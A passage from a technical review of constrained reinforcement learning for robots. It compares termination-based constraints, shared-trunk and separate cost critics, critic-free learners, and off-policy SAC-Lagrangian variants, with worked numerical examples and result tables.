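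In the harder maze, this learner succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 1 for PPO-Lagrangian and none for CPO. Early termination may account for only part of the gap, because this learner is also off-policy and uses recurrent networks, while the other two are on-policy.

Sun and colleagues set the budget to zero even for tasks that allowed 25 or 50 unsafe steps, and ended the episode at the first one. In a car task, this gave lower cost and higher reward than adding the remaining budget and time to the observation. The stricter problem may have been easier to learn. A zero budget would be a poor substitute for the original one in a task where the agent can't reach the goal without some cost.

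### Ending reward with a probability

Constraints as Terminations (CaT), from Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, softens the ending. A violation at step t ends the agent's reward with probability δ_t, which depends on how serious the violation is. The reward at step t then counts only if no termination has happened up to and including that step, which has probability (1 − δ_0)(1 − δ_1)…(1 − δ_t). Weighting each reward by this probability and by the discount gives the objective:

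maximise E[Σ_t (Π_{k=0}^{t} γ(1 − δ_k)) r_t]

The product has one more factor of γ than usual, but this scales every policy's total equally. Without that extra factor, the value of an action is:

Q(s, a) = (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

Suppose the robot earns 3 for crossing a hazard and 1 for going round it, which involves no violation. The future value V(s′) is the same either way, and γ = 0.99.

| δ for crossing | Value of crossing if V(s′) = 100 | Value of crossing if V(s′) = 10 |
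|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102.0 | 12.9 |
| 0.01 | 101.0 | 12.8 |
| 0.05 | 96.9 | 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 76.5 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Going round, for comparison | 100.0 | 10.9 |

Going round is better for any δ above 2% when the future reward is worth 100, but only for δ above 15% when it is worth 10. A violation takes away a share of the robot's future reward, whereas a multiplier sets a fixed penalty. An untrained robot expects little reward, so it has little to lose by trying something unsafe.

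CaT calculates δ from the amounts by which the robot exceeds its limits:

δ = max over i of [p_i × min(1, v_i/m_i)]

For constraint i, v_i is the size of the violation, m_i is a running average of the largest violation in each batch, and p_i is the highest termination probability that the designer allows. If a motor exceeds its torque limit by 0.6, m_i is 1.2 and p_i is 0.25, then δ is 0.125. A second, milder violation at the same step doesn't change δ, because the formula takes the maximum. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) explains that taking the maximum instead of the sum keeps several simultaneous violations from producing an overwhelming penalty and lets designers add constraints without retuning the others.

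Scaling by m_i keeps the signal strong as the robot improves. But if m_i halves to 0.6, the same torque violation has a δ of 0.25. The critic's target then changes even if the policy has not, so the target drifts in CaT even without a multiplier.

In PPO, the program multiplies each reward by 1 − δ and replaces the yes-or-no flag for the end of an episode with δ. The simulation continues, so the robot can practise recovering from a violation.

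### CaT on a four-legged robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, to follow speed commands under more than 60 constraint terms. They treated body or knee collisions and excessive foot forces as hard constraints, with p = 1. The other constraints, such as torque limits, were soft, with p rising from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The table gives averages over four training runs on flat ground in simulation.

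| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| ET-MDP rule | 0 | – |
| Hard constraints only | 0 | – |

N-P3O, Chane-Sane and colleagues' version of the P3O method with a switchable penalty and separate cost critics, converged only after they turned two walking-style constraints into rewards. Their ET-MDP baseline, which set δ to 1 after any violation but left out the recurrent networks of Sun and colleagues, failed. They suggest that this happened because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never received any reward to learn from. Making every constraint hard also failed, so the choice of p can decide whether the robot learns at all.

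On a real obstacle course, the robot cleared 79% of obstacles and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. Another version, which replaced the reward for following speed commands with a constraint, cleared 91% of obstacles but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time.

Chane-Sane and colleagues say CaT has no computational overhead. It must calculate δ, but this takes only a few operations per constraint, and no extra network needs training. They report about an hour of training on one graphics processor for flat ground and ten hours for obstacles, but give no comparable times for N-P3O. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes the extra computation as negligible even with many constraints, in contrast to methods that need a value function for each constraint.

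Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) later compared terminations with ordinary penalties in *LoComposition*. They trained the four-legged Unitree Go2 on rough terrain with five kinds of limit, each with p = 0.25. The violation rate below is for the combination of limit and joint with the most frequent violations. Cost of transport is the energy used per unit of weight and distance.

| How the limits entered training | Violation rate | Cost of transport | Terrain level reached |
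|---|---|---|---|
| CaT | 0.50% | 0.28 | 3.11 |
| Penalties subtracted from the reward | 1.9% | 0.34 | 3.01 |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 13.3% | 0.64 | 3.0 |
| No limits | 53.4% | 1.53 | 2.5 |

The subtracted penalties shared a single weight. Kordos and colleagues tried only three values for it, and only one produced a stable gait. Separate or adaptive weights might have narrowed the gap. None of the alternatives had a cost critic. Kordos and colleagues also found that CaT can efficiently enforce constraints that worsen performance. When they added constraints on how long and how often the feet touched the ground, the cost of transport rose to 0.43 and the terrain level fell to 2.65.

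### Terminations with stored experience

An off-policy learner reuses old steps, but δ depends on the settings p and m, which change during training, so a stored δ would become outdated. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) therefore stores the size of each violation and recalculates δ whenever the learner draws the step from memory.

They first trained a policy with PPO and CaT, using terrain information that only the simulator has. This policy generated 2 million steps of experience for a second, off-policy learner, which controlled the robot from camera images. On most terrain levels, the resulting policy exceeded the torque limit less than 4% of the time and the body-tilt limit less than 10% of the time, counting only successful runs. A version without CaT in the second stage got further over the terrain but violated the constraints much more often. On the real robot,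 success rates were 85% for climbing, 70% for leaping and 100% for crawling. The learner had no cost critic, but it trained ten reward critics to stabilise off-policy learning.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of off-policy termination. The method multiplies the reward and the discount factor by a survival probability α = exp(−kc), where c is the step's total violation and k sets the strictness. This is the same construction as CaT, with δ = 1 − α. Like SoloParkour, the learners store the raw violations and recalculate α.

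With SAC, the designer must also decide what happens to the bonus for randomness after a termination. Of their two learners, AS-SAC ends this bonus together with the reward, while VT-MPO ends only the reward and keeps its limits on policy changes. On a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, VT-MPO took 21 million steps to match the most realistic gait of a specialised method, which took 90 million. Each result is an average of three runs.

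### Why terminations miss a numerical budget

CaT limits how often violations happen but has no setting for a total budget, such as 25 unsafe steps. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this sufficient for most robot control, where a torque limit applies at every moment. Tuning δ doesn't enforce a budget in tasks that have one.

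The table uses k = 0.05, so each unsafe step has about a 5% chance of ending the reward. It gives the chance that the reward lasts to the end of an episode under three policies.

| Unsafe steps per episode | Average | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 29% |
| 100 in a quarter of episodes, otherwise none | 25 | 75% |
| 100 in 40% of episodes, otherwise none | 40 | 60% |

The third policy is well over a budget of 25 but survives twice as often as the first, which meets the budget. Terminations favour policies that concentrate their violations in a few episodes, because reward can end only once in each episode. Sauté RL instead favours policies that spread their violations across episodes. With a budget of 25, it penalises the second and third policies but not the first.

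Milosevic and colleagues describe a special case where survival does determine the cost. If accumulated cost follows an exponential distribution with the right scale, the discounted cost is at most d exactly when the survival probability, averaged over the discounted horizon, is at least 1/(1 + kd). With k = 0.1 and a discounted budget of 2.5, the required survival probability is 80%. To enforce such a minimum, they propose a second critic that predicts survival. One such critic is enough for any number of constraints, but it means the design again has an extra network.

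They checked this on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. On a button-pressing task that doesn't fit the special case, AS-SAC either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward, depending on k. On a navigation task, neither learner met the limit of 25 after 1 million steps. AS-SAC's average cost was 23.3 after 3 million steps, with a spread of 11.4.

### When ending the reward is a relief

Terminations can also reward violations. Suppose the robot loses 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, so a safe future is worth −100. A violation with δ = 0.5 raises this to 0.5 × (−1 − 99) = −50, so the robot learns to break the constraint.

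CaT therefore assumes that rewards are never negative. SoloParkour adds a bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any remaining negative total to zero. Milosevic and colleagues add a constant to the reward on Safety Gymnasium and show that it acts as a multiplier on the survival probability, so it isn't a neutral correction. In the hazard example, adding 1 to every reward raises the future value from 100 to 200, and the δ needed to deter crossing falls from 2% to 1%. A designer who shifts the reward also has to retune the termination probabilities.

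## Sharing one network body, or doing without critics

A learner can also save computation, without changing the task, by predicting reward and cost from one network body or by dropping the critics and using the totals it records in each episode. Both methods keep reward and cost separate until the policy update, so changes in λ cause no target drift.

### One body, several heads

A shared-trunk critic has one set of hidden layers, called the trunk, and a small output layer, called a head, for each signal. The robot's trunk might compute the distances to the goal and to the nearest hazard, which the reward and cost heads weight differently. Each additional constraint requires only one more head.

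Some programs put the policy on the same trunk as well. *Optimizer Architecture in Stable-Baselines3 for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about adding costs to a popular software library, gives the joint loss for this arrangement:

L = L_policy + w_1 L_reward + w_2 L_cost

L_reward and L_cost are the prediction errors of the two value heads, and the designer chooses the weights w_1 and w_2. The multiplier λ sets how much the predicted cost counts in the policy update, whereas w_2 sets how much errors in predicting cost count when training the network, so raising w_2 doesn't directly make the robot more careful.

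The trunk receives the sum of all the gradients, so a signal with large errors can dominate its updates. Suppose a mini-batch has 64 steps, and the reward head is off by 1 on each, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. One step leads to a collision with a cost of 50 that the cost head did not predict. For a squared error, the gradient at the output is twice the error, so the collision contributes 100, while the 64 reward gradients partly cancel and typically add up to about 16. The trunk changes mainly to fit one collision, and the reward head (and the policy, if it shares the trunk) must then adjust to the altered features.

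A rare but small cost causes the opposite problem. If the cost is zero at nearly every step, the cost head can keep its loss low by always predicting zero, and the trunk learns features useful only for reward.

Weights can correct a difference in scale. Multiplying all costs by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100, so dividing w_2 by 100 cancels the increase. The designer can instead divide the value targets by their typical size and convert the predictions back before computing advantages, but neither method provides more examples of a rare event.

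### One optimiser or several

An optimiser turns gradients into parameter changes. Stable-Baselines3 uses one optimiser for the whole network, while OmniSafe and Safe Policy Optimization use separate ones. The blog post compares four arrangements on a toy network with two heads, one trained to output 1 and the other 100.

| Optimisers | What updates the trunk | The post's assessment |
|---|---|---|
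| One per head | Only one of them | Can be unstable, because it ignores the trunk's effect on the other head |
| One per head | Both, so the trunk moves twice per step | Converges faster, but may be unstable in harder problems |
| One, with a single learning rate | The same optimiser | Stable, but may underperform |
| One, with a higher learning rate for the larger output | The same optimiser | Reaches a better solution in longer training |

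The success of the last arrangement surprised the post's author, who had expected a large loss to need a smaller learning rate. The likely explanation is that the Adam optimiser moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the loss is, so a head that must reach 100 needs more or larger steps than one that must reach 1. In the trunk, a single Adam optimiser rescales only the sum of the gradients, so the larger signal still dominates. Two optimisers rescale the gradients separately, which gives the signals similar influence but moves the trunk twice.

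The author also tried raising the cost critic's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 while keeping the trunk, policy and reward critic at 0.0003. The test used two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs of 5 million steps each. The post describes the result as a huge improvement, but it shows only learning curves, without final figures. The test did not include rescaled costs or a fully separate cost critic.

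A designer can also stop a value head's gradient before it reaches the trunk. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system for robots in unlit factories, does this because its policy runs on a large audio and depth network, and duplicating it would take a lot of computation. The value head uses the network's output, but its errors change only the head. This protects the policy while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the returns. The same block would work for a cost head, but it would limit the head to features that the policy's training produces. If the policy has not yet learned to represent hazards, the cost head can't correct that.

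### Ten costs on a walking robot

The savings from a shared trunk grow with the number of constraints. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot under 11 constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. The other five limit averages, such as the speed of a foot while it is on the ground.

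Their learner has one critic for reward and a second, multi-head critic for the costs. It is therefore a hybrid and not a single-network design: the costs share a trunk with each other but not with the reward. The policy maximises

J_r + (1/t) Σ_k log(d_k − J_k)

where J_k is the total for cost k, d_k is its limit and t sets how sharply the penalty rises near the limit. The logarithm falls without bound as a cost approaches its limit, and it is undefined beyond it. An untrained robot breaks many limits, so Kim and colleagues temporarily raise each one to

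max(d_k, J_k + αd_k)

With α = 0.02, a robot that averages 40 unsafe steps against a budget of 25 gets a temporary limit of 40.5. The limit then falls as the robot's average falls, stopping at 25. As in P3O, each constraint needs its own cost estimate.

Kim and colleagues compared the multi-head critic with ten independent cost critics of the same size, and with ten smaller ones that together had as many parameters as the multi-head critic. They measured the time spent training the cost critics and computing the cost advantages.

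| Cost critics for ten constraints | Time (seconds) | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| One trunk with ten heads | 0.23 | 0.468 ± 0.120 |
| Ten full-size networks | 0.56 | 0.435 ± 0.139 |
| Ten small networks | 0.33 | 0.534 ± 0.205 |

The shared trunk took 59% less time than the full-size networks and earned a similar reward. Its predictions were slightly less accurate on average, but the difference was well within the spread. The small networks were slower than the shared trunk and predicted less accurately, so sharing made better use of the same number of parameters.

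These costs suit a shared trunk. They all depend on the same joints and feet, and many are proportions between 0 and 1, so no single cost is likely to dominate the others. Kim and colleagues also standardise each advantage before the policy update. The reward critic is separate, so reward and cost don't conflict in the trunk. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a trunk shared by the reward and all the costs would perform.

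The choice of policy update also affects scaling, since the time it took grew linearly with the number of constraints under CPO but hardly changed with the logarithmic penalty. All seven robots met their limits in simulation. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, one real robot had average costs of 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, each against a limit of 0.025.

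### Shared and separate bodies compared

More recent experiments favour shared layers with separate outputs, but most of them study related problems. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, where one agent trains in several environments at once, a critic with a head for each environment learned much faster than fully separate value networks. Making a single-output critic about five times larger did not close the gap. The result may not carry over directly to cost critics. A value network for one environment presumably trains only on that environment's data, but a separate cost critic can train on every step the agent takes, so it loses the shared features but none of the data.

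Rescaling may not always help. In the same experiments, adding PopArt, which automatically normalises value targets, cut the multi-head critic's average gain on a set of training levels from 24.2% to 10.0%.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared separate critic heads with a single head when training image generators on three different rewards. On all three, separate heads on a shared body did better, which the paper attributes to less interference and a better fit to each reward's scale. Briefly training the critic alone, before the policy started to change, also improved the result on a sparse reward. Both versions used a shared body, so the comparison supports separate outputs but doesn't test separate networks.

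The closest evidence from safe learning comes from *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains agents on a fixed dataset. It compares reward and cost agents that share a network body against fully separate ones. With a version of SAC, sharing raised the reward on one velocity task from −0.78 to 0.89, and the cost-focused agent earned more reward in 34 tasks. But whole agents shared layers in this experiment, so the gain may come from the policies rather than the critics.

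*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared-trunk critic outside robotics. Its three agents search a database of linked facts to answer questions, under limits on edits, steps and text length. The critic has one head for the task and one for each cost, and each cost has its own multiplier. In a constrained test, the learner met its limits only 34% of the time, compared with 11.7% for a similar learner without constraints. This shows that the constraint mechanism as a whole helps, but doesn't separate the effect of the heads from that of the multipliers.

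None of these experiments compares a shared trunk for reward and cost with two full critics under the same multiplier update. A designer who wants to share a trunk should therefore run that comparison on the intended task and check each head's error separately.

### Safety-biased steps from sampled returns

A learner without critics uses the total reward and total cost that followed each action. Subtracting an average from each total gives a Monte Carlo advantage.

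Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *Safety-Biased Policy Optimisation*, built a learner of this kind called SB-TRPO. It aims for no unsafe steps at all and has no budget or multiplier. Each update begins with two separate trust-region steps. Δ_r is the permitted step that raises reward the most, and Δ_c is the permitted step that lowers cost the most. The learner then mixes them:

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

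Let a be the predicted change in cost from the reward step, and b the predicted change from the cost step, which is negative. The mixing weight is

μ = max(0, (a − βb)/(a − b))

The safety bias β is the share of the best possible cost reduction that every update must achieve. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 0.5, the cost step would lower it by 1, and β is 0.75. Then μ = (0.5 + 0.75)/1.5 = 0.83, and the mixed step lowers the cost by the required 0.75. If the reward step already lowered the cost by 0.8, μ would be zero and the learner would take only the reward step. In the first case, with β = 1 instead, it would take only the cost step.

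Finally, the learner shortens the step until it stays within the trust region and the batch estimate of the cost does not rise. Assuming exact gradients, Kanwar and colleagues prove that a small enough step lowers the cost, and that it doesn't lower the reward if the cost step and the reward gradient don't point in opposing directions.

Unlike CPO, SB-TRPO still pursues reward while recovering from a violation. Kanwar and colleagues argue that CPO with a zero budget gets stuck in useless safe behaviour, such as staying in a corner, because leaving it would temporarily raise cost. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO had a higher average reward than CPO (1.5 compared with −1.5) but took more unsafe steps (a cost of 16 compared with 9.3). SB-TRPO can't directly enforce a budget of 25, but its mixed step could replace CPO's recovery phase in a learner that has one.

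### What the critics added

Kanwar and colleagues left out the critics to save time and avoid errors in the critics' estimates, then tested a version with both a reward critic and a cost critic. The table gives the safe reward, which counts every episode with a violation as zero, followed in brackets by the share of episodes without a violation.

| Version | β | Car Goal | Point Goal | Car Circle | Swimmer Velocity |
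|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critics | 0.75 | 1.4 (66%) | 1.6 (68%) | 7.5 (99%) | 48 (98%) |
| Two critics | 0.75 | 5.9 (40%) | 5.0 (51%) | 10.2 (96%) | 0.67 (100%) |
| Two critics | 0.8 | 2.3 (62%) | 1.7 (69%) | 8 (99%) | 18 (98%) |

At β = 0.75, the critics raised the reward on the first three tasks but made violations more common. Raising β to 0.8 brought the share of safe episodes close to that of the critic-free version and removed most of the extra reward. Comparing the versions only at β = 0.75 would therefore confuse the effect of the critics with the effect of a different balance between reward and safety. At similar safety, the critics helped somewhat on Car Goal and made little difference on Point Goal and Car Circle. On Swimmer Velocity, the critic-free version got more reward, but results varied widely between runs, with a spread of 26 without critics and 35 with them at β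 = 0.8.

The difference in computing time was much larger. Kanwar and colleagues timed the updates for one epoch of 20,000 environment steps on Point Goal. The number of steps per critic below is calculated from their settings, assuming each listed iteration is a full pass over the batch.

| Learner | Gradient steps per critic | Update time per epoch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO without critics | 0 | 0.26 |
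| C-TRPO | 790 | 3.32 |
| RCPO | 1,570 | 4.40 |
| PCPO | 1,570 | 5.74 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1,570 | 5.85 |
| CPO | 1,570 | 6.59 |
| SB-TRPO with two critics | 1,570 | 8.12 |
| FOCOPS | 12,520 | 53.54 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12,520 | 69.83 |
| P3O | 12,520 | 78.05 |
| CUP | 12,520 | 84.60 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 12,520 | 88.32 |

C-TRPO, PCPO and CUP are other constrained methods related to CPO. Over a training run of 1,000 epochs, the updates would take about 4 minutes for SB-TRPO without critics, 2.3 hours for SB-TRPO with critics and 19 hours for PPO-Lagrangian, not counting the time to simulate the robot.

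The learner with both critics is 31 times slower than the fast version, which has neither. The cost critic causes only part of this slowdown, and an ordinary learner without constraints would usually keep the reward critic. The two critics together added 7.86 seconds. If they take equally long, which is plausible because they have the same size and settings, the cost critic accounts for about 3.9 seconds. The released code includes a version with only a reward critic, which could be used to measure this directly, but the paper gives no results for it.

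Most of the spread in running time comes from how much each program trains its networks. PPO-Lagrangian makes up to 40 passes over the data in mini-batches of 64 steps, while TRPO-Lagrangian makes 10 passes in mini-batches of 128. PPO-Lagrangian therefore makes up to eight times as many critic updates, and it also updates its policy at each one, so a twelvefold difference in time is unsurprising. C-TRPO makes half as many critic updates as TRPO-Lagrangian and takes 57% of the time. All three have a cost critic.

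Even learners with the same critic settings range from 4.40 to 8.12 seconds, so differences of a few seconds may come from the code or the machine. The paper states that SB-TRPO is at least 20 times faster than every baseline, but by its own figures SB-TRPO is 13 times faster than C-TRPO and 17 times faster than RCPO. A designer who finds critics too slow could first try fewer passes or larger mini-batches.

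### When sampled returns are too noisy

Sampled returns depend on luck as well as on the robot's choices, so learning from them can take many samples. Suppose crossing a hazard has an expected cost 6 higher than going round it, and later hazards make the total cost vary with a standard deviation of 10. The robot needs about 22 samples of each choice before the difference is twice its standard error. If the standard deviation is 20, it needs about 89. A critic reduces this noise by predicting later costs or by providing a baseline.

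Long episodes make the noise worse. If each step adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of an undiscounted total grows in proportion to the number of steps left. Discounting limits this growth. With γ = 0.99, the variance can't exceed that of about 50 undiscounted steps. Rare costs are also hard to estimate from samples. If an action causes a collision 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 37% chance of containing no collision. A cost critic can use data from similar states and earlier batches, but it can't predict a danger that never appears in its data.

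Wei, Pu and colleagues measured when larger batches make up for the noise in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026). They compared PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a critic-free method best known from language models. GRPO runs several episodes from the same starting state and compares each episode's total reward with the group's average. The tests used a pendulum and the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, with a single reward at the end of each episode and no constraints.

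The table gives the smallest batch size, in episodes, at and above which GRPO stayed ahead. One version of PPO relied heavily on its critic's predictions, while the other gave sampled returns much more weight.

| Task | Steps per episode | Against heavy reliance on the critic | Against light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
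| HalfCheetah | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,096 | PPO ahead at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tied at 65,536 | PPO ahead at 65,536 |

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the gradient. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

c/√(1 + ν/B)

where c measures systematic error in the direction and ν measures noise. A cosine of 1 means that the directions agree, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but leaves c unchanged, so an inaccurate critic eventually holds PPO back. For GRPO on HalfCheetah, ν rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes. With c = 1 and 64 episodes per batch, the cosine falls from 0.55 to 0.13.

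PPO also did about as well when its critic served only as a baseline and all later rewards came from samples. This suggests a compromise for constrained learning, in which the critic reduces noise but its predictions of later costs don't enter the advantage. The critic still needs just as much training.

SB-TRPO collects only 20 episodes per epoch if each lasts 1,000 steps, far fewer than GRPO needed on the longer tasks. But the settings differ, because SB-TRPO receives reward and cost throughout the episode and credits each action only with what follows it. One episode therefore supplies many useful, if related, samples. The results show that critic-free learning can work with small batches on some Safety Gymnasium tasks, but they don't establish a safe minimum batch size.

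*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found a similar limit in standard control tasks. Critic-free methods did much worse than PPO in long tasks where episodes always ran to the end, but they could be effective in short ones such as balancing a pole. Early termination also mattered, because an episode that stops after a fall gives a clearer signal than one that continues. Ending episodes at a violation might therefore make sampled returns more useful in constrained learning, although these experiments did not test that.

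Computing a sampled return also requires data from the rest of the episode. In Lim and Yoo's massively parallel setup, a robot takes only 10 steps between updates, so a cost that arises 50 steps after a bad turn falls outside the batch. The learner must then collect longer rollouts or use a critic to estimate the remaining costs.

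## Training off-policy with separate or combined critics

An off-policy learner stores individual steps, trains on each of them many times, and uses its critics to estimate the rewards and costs that follow. It doesn't need long, fresh rollouts and can learn from less experience, but it depends heavily on its critics. A cost critic that underestimates costs can lead directly to an unsafe policy.

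### One update of SAC-Lagrangian

The standard off-policy baseline is SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost critic and a multiplier to soft actor-critic. OmniSafe's version has these networks:

| Network | Trained | Target copies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | 1 |
| Reward critic | 2 | 2 |
| Cost critic | 1 | 1 |

A target copy is a duplicate of a network that moves a small fraction of the way, often 0.5%, towards the original after each update. The critics learn from the copies' predictions, so their training targets change slowly. OmniSafe's SAC code doesn't use the policy's target copy to compute reward targets. Its plain SAC builds a cost critic, as the constrained version does, so comparing the two programs' memory use wouldn't show how much memory that critic adds.

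The robot stores each step as a state, action, reward, cost and next state. The learner then draws a random batch, typically of 256 steps, and samples a new action a′ from the current policy for each next state s′. It trains both reward critics towards

y_r = r + γ[min(Q̄_1(s′, a′), Q̄_2(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where the bars mark target copies and the last term is SAC's bonus for randomness. The cost critic has a simpler target:

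y_c = c + γQ̄_c(s′, a′)

If the step ended the episode, each target is just the reward or cost of that step. The policy then minimises the loss in OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian code:

[α log π(a|s) − min(Q_1(s, a), Q_2(s, a)) + λQ_c(s, a)] / (1 + λ)

The action a in this loss is also a new sample. PPO scores only actions the robot has taken, but SAC updates its policy along the gradient of the critics' estimates, towards actions the robot may never have tried. The policy can therefore drift towards actions that the critics wrongly rate as good.

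### Old data for the critics, fresh data for the multiplier

The critics can learn from old steps because entering a hazard has a cost of 1 under any policy, and the next action in the target comes from the current policy. Using old costs to update the multiplier, however, could move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the memory holds 500,000 steps from an early policy with 60 unsafe steps per episode and 500,000 from recent policies with 15. The average is 37.5, so with a budget of 25, a multiplier based on the whole memory would keep rising even though the robot is now well within the budget.

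OmniSafe updates λ from logged episode costs after every round of network updates. It does this even if no new episode has finished, so it can use the same logged costs many times. With the ordinary update rule and a step size of 0.0005, exceeding the limit by 15 unsafe steps raises λ by 0.0075 per update, or 7.5 over 1,000 updates.

Some learners instead compare the cost critic's average estimate with the budget, which lets them update λ without waiting for an episode to end. The budget then has to be in the critic's discounted units. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert it as follows for episodes of T steps:

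d = d_episode × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

For 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this gives 2.5. The conversion is most accurate when unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode.

Basing the multiplier on the critic's estimate removes a safeguard. If the critic underestimates every cost by half, a multiplier based on measured episodes makes up for the error, as in the on-policy case. One based on the critic stops rising when the estimate is 2.5, even though the true figure is 5, or 50 unsafe steps per episode. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes training that alternates between policy and multiplier updates as highly susceptible to errors in the cost estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) bases the multiplier on measured episode costs so that it doesn't depend on the critic's errors.

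### A combined critic on the same memory

A learner with a combined critic can use the same memory, but it should store r and c separately. If it stored only r − λc, the memory would fill with rewards computed under many different multipliers. For example, an unsafe step with r = 0.3 and c = 1 would be stored as −0.2 when λ was 0.5, but it should count as −1.7 when λ is 2. The learner can recompute r − λc whenever it draws a step, which is known as relabelling and takes one multiplication and one subtraction.

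Relabelling also helps when λ falls after the robot has stopped visiting risky places. The replay memory may still contain steps from those places, so the combined critic can correct their values without new visits, whereas an on-policy learner would have to go back.

However, relabelling corrects only the part of the target that comes from the stored step. The rest comes from the target copy, which still reflects the old λ. In the earlier two-loop example, the safe loop becomes the better choice when λ jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. With γ = 0.99 and a target copy that moves 0.5% per update, a combined critic needs about 13,700 updates to rank the loops correctly, even if it fits every target perfectly. At one update per environment step, that is almost 14 episodes of 1,000 steps.

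PPO reduces this target drift by using multi-step targets, but SAC can't use them as freely because an older policy chose the later actions in a stored sequence.

### Why the lower estimate is the wrong one for cost

Training pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, so it favours actions whose reward the critics overestimate or whose cost they underestimate. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 8, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten cost estimates will be about 3.4 on average.

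The targets then pass such errors from state to state. If each target understates the next state's cost by 0.01, a critic with γ = 0.99 eventually underestimates the total discounted cost by about 1. If the same critic is used to set the multiplier, a robot with a discounted budget of 2.5 can settle at about 35 unsafe steps per episode instead of 25.

SAC uses the lower of two reward estimates to reduce overestimation. For cost, the cautious choice is the higher estimate. Reusing the reward code for a pair of cost critics, and so keeping the minimum, makes underestimation of cost worse. SAC-Lagrangian has only one cost critic, so it has no second estimate to guard against either error.

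A pair of combined critics can only compare totals. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the robot is again choosing between crossing a hazard and going round it. Going round has a reward of 9 and a cost of 2, for a total of 7.8, and both critics estimate this correctly. Their errors for crossing are different:

| Estimate for crossing | Reward | Cost | Reward − 0.6 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 12 | 8 | 7.2 |
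| Critic A | 13 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Critic B | 11 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Lower total | 11 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Lower reward, higher cost | 11 | 8 | 6.2 |

The lower total, 8.0, comes from critic B, which has the lower estimate of the cost. The robot therefore crosses, although going round is better. Combined critics would output only the numbers in the last column, so the learner couldn't detect that the lower total came with the lower cost estimate. With separate estimates, the learner can combine the lower reward with the higher cost, and the robot goes round. But the resulting total of 6.2 is well below the true 7.2, so being cautious about both reward and cost can also make the robot miss good actions.

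### Counting falls under different rules

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules on four simulated walking robots. A fall ended the episode. One value covered staying upright and moving forward, the other covered the effort used, and the learner added them with equal, fixed weights. The learner maximised both values, so the lower estimate of each was the cautious one. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, with the standard deviation over ten training runs.

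| Rule | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critic pairs, lower estimate of each value | 16 ± 9 | 19 ± 10 | 22 ± 7 | 912 ± 83 |
| Two-headed critics, lower estimate of each value | 19 ± 14 | 88 ± 31 | 21 ± 12 | 970 ± 11 |
| Two-headed critics, lower total | 253 ± 227 | 62 ± 19 | 31 ± 16 | 968 ± 25 |
| COP-Q | 7 ± 6 | 13 ± 6 | 23 ± 13 | 31 ± 22 |

The critics in this test had separate outputs for the two values, but the learner chose the critic with the lower total, as it would with combined critics. This led to far more falls on Hopper than using separate critic pairs, though results varied greatly between runs. The learner using this rule learned quickly on Hopper and Walker2d, so the falls did not come from slow learning. On Humanoid, all three simpler rules failed, so being cautious about each value separately was not enough there.

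COP-Q estimates how the errors in the two values are related. It needs at least three critics, each with a shared trunk and two heads, and uses the spread of their predictions. The adjusted estimates are:

safety: μ_s − βσ_s u_s

reward: μ_r − βσ_r[ρu_s + √(1 − ρ²)u_r]

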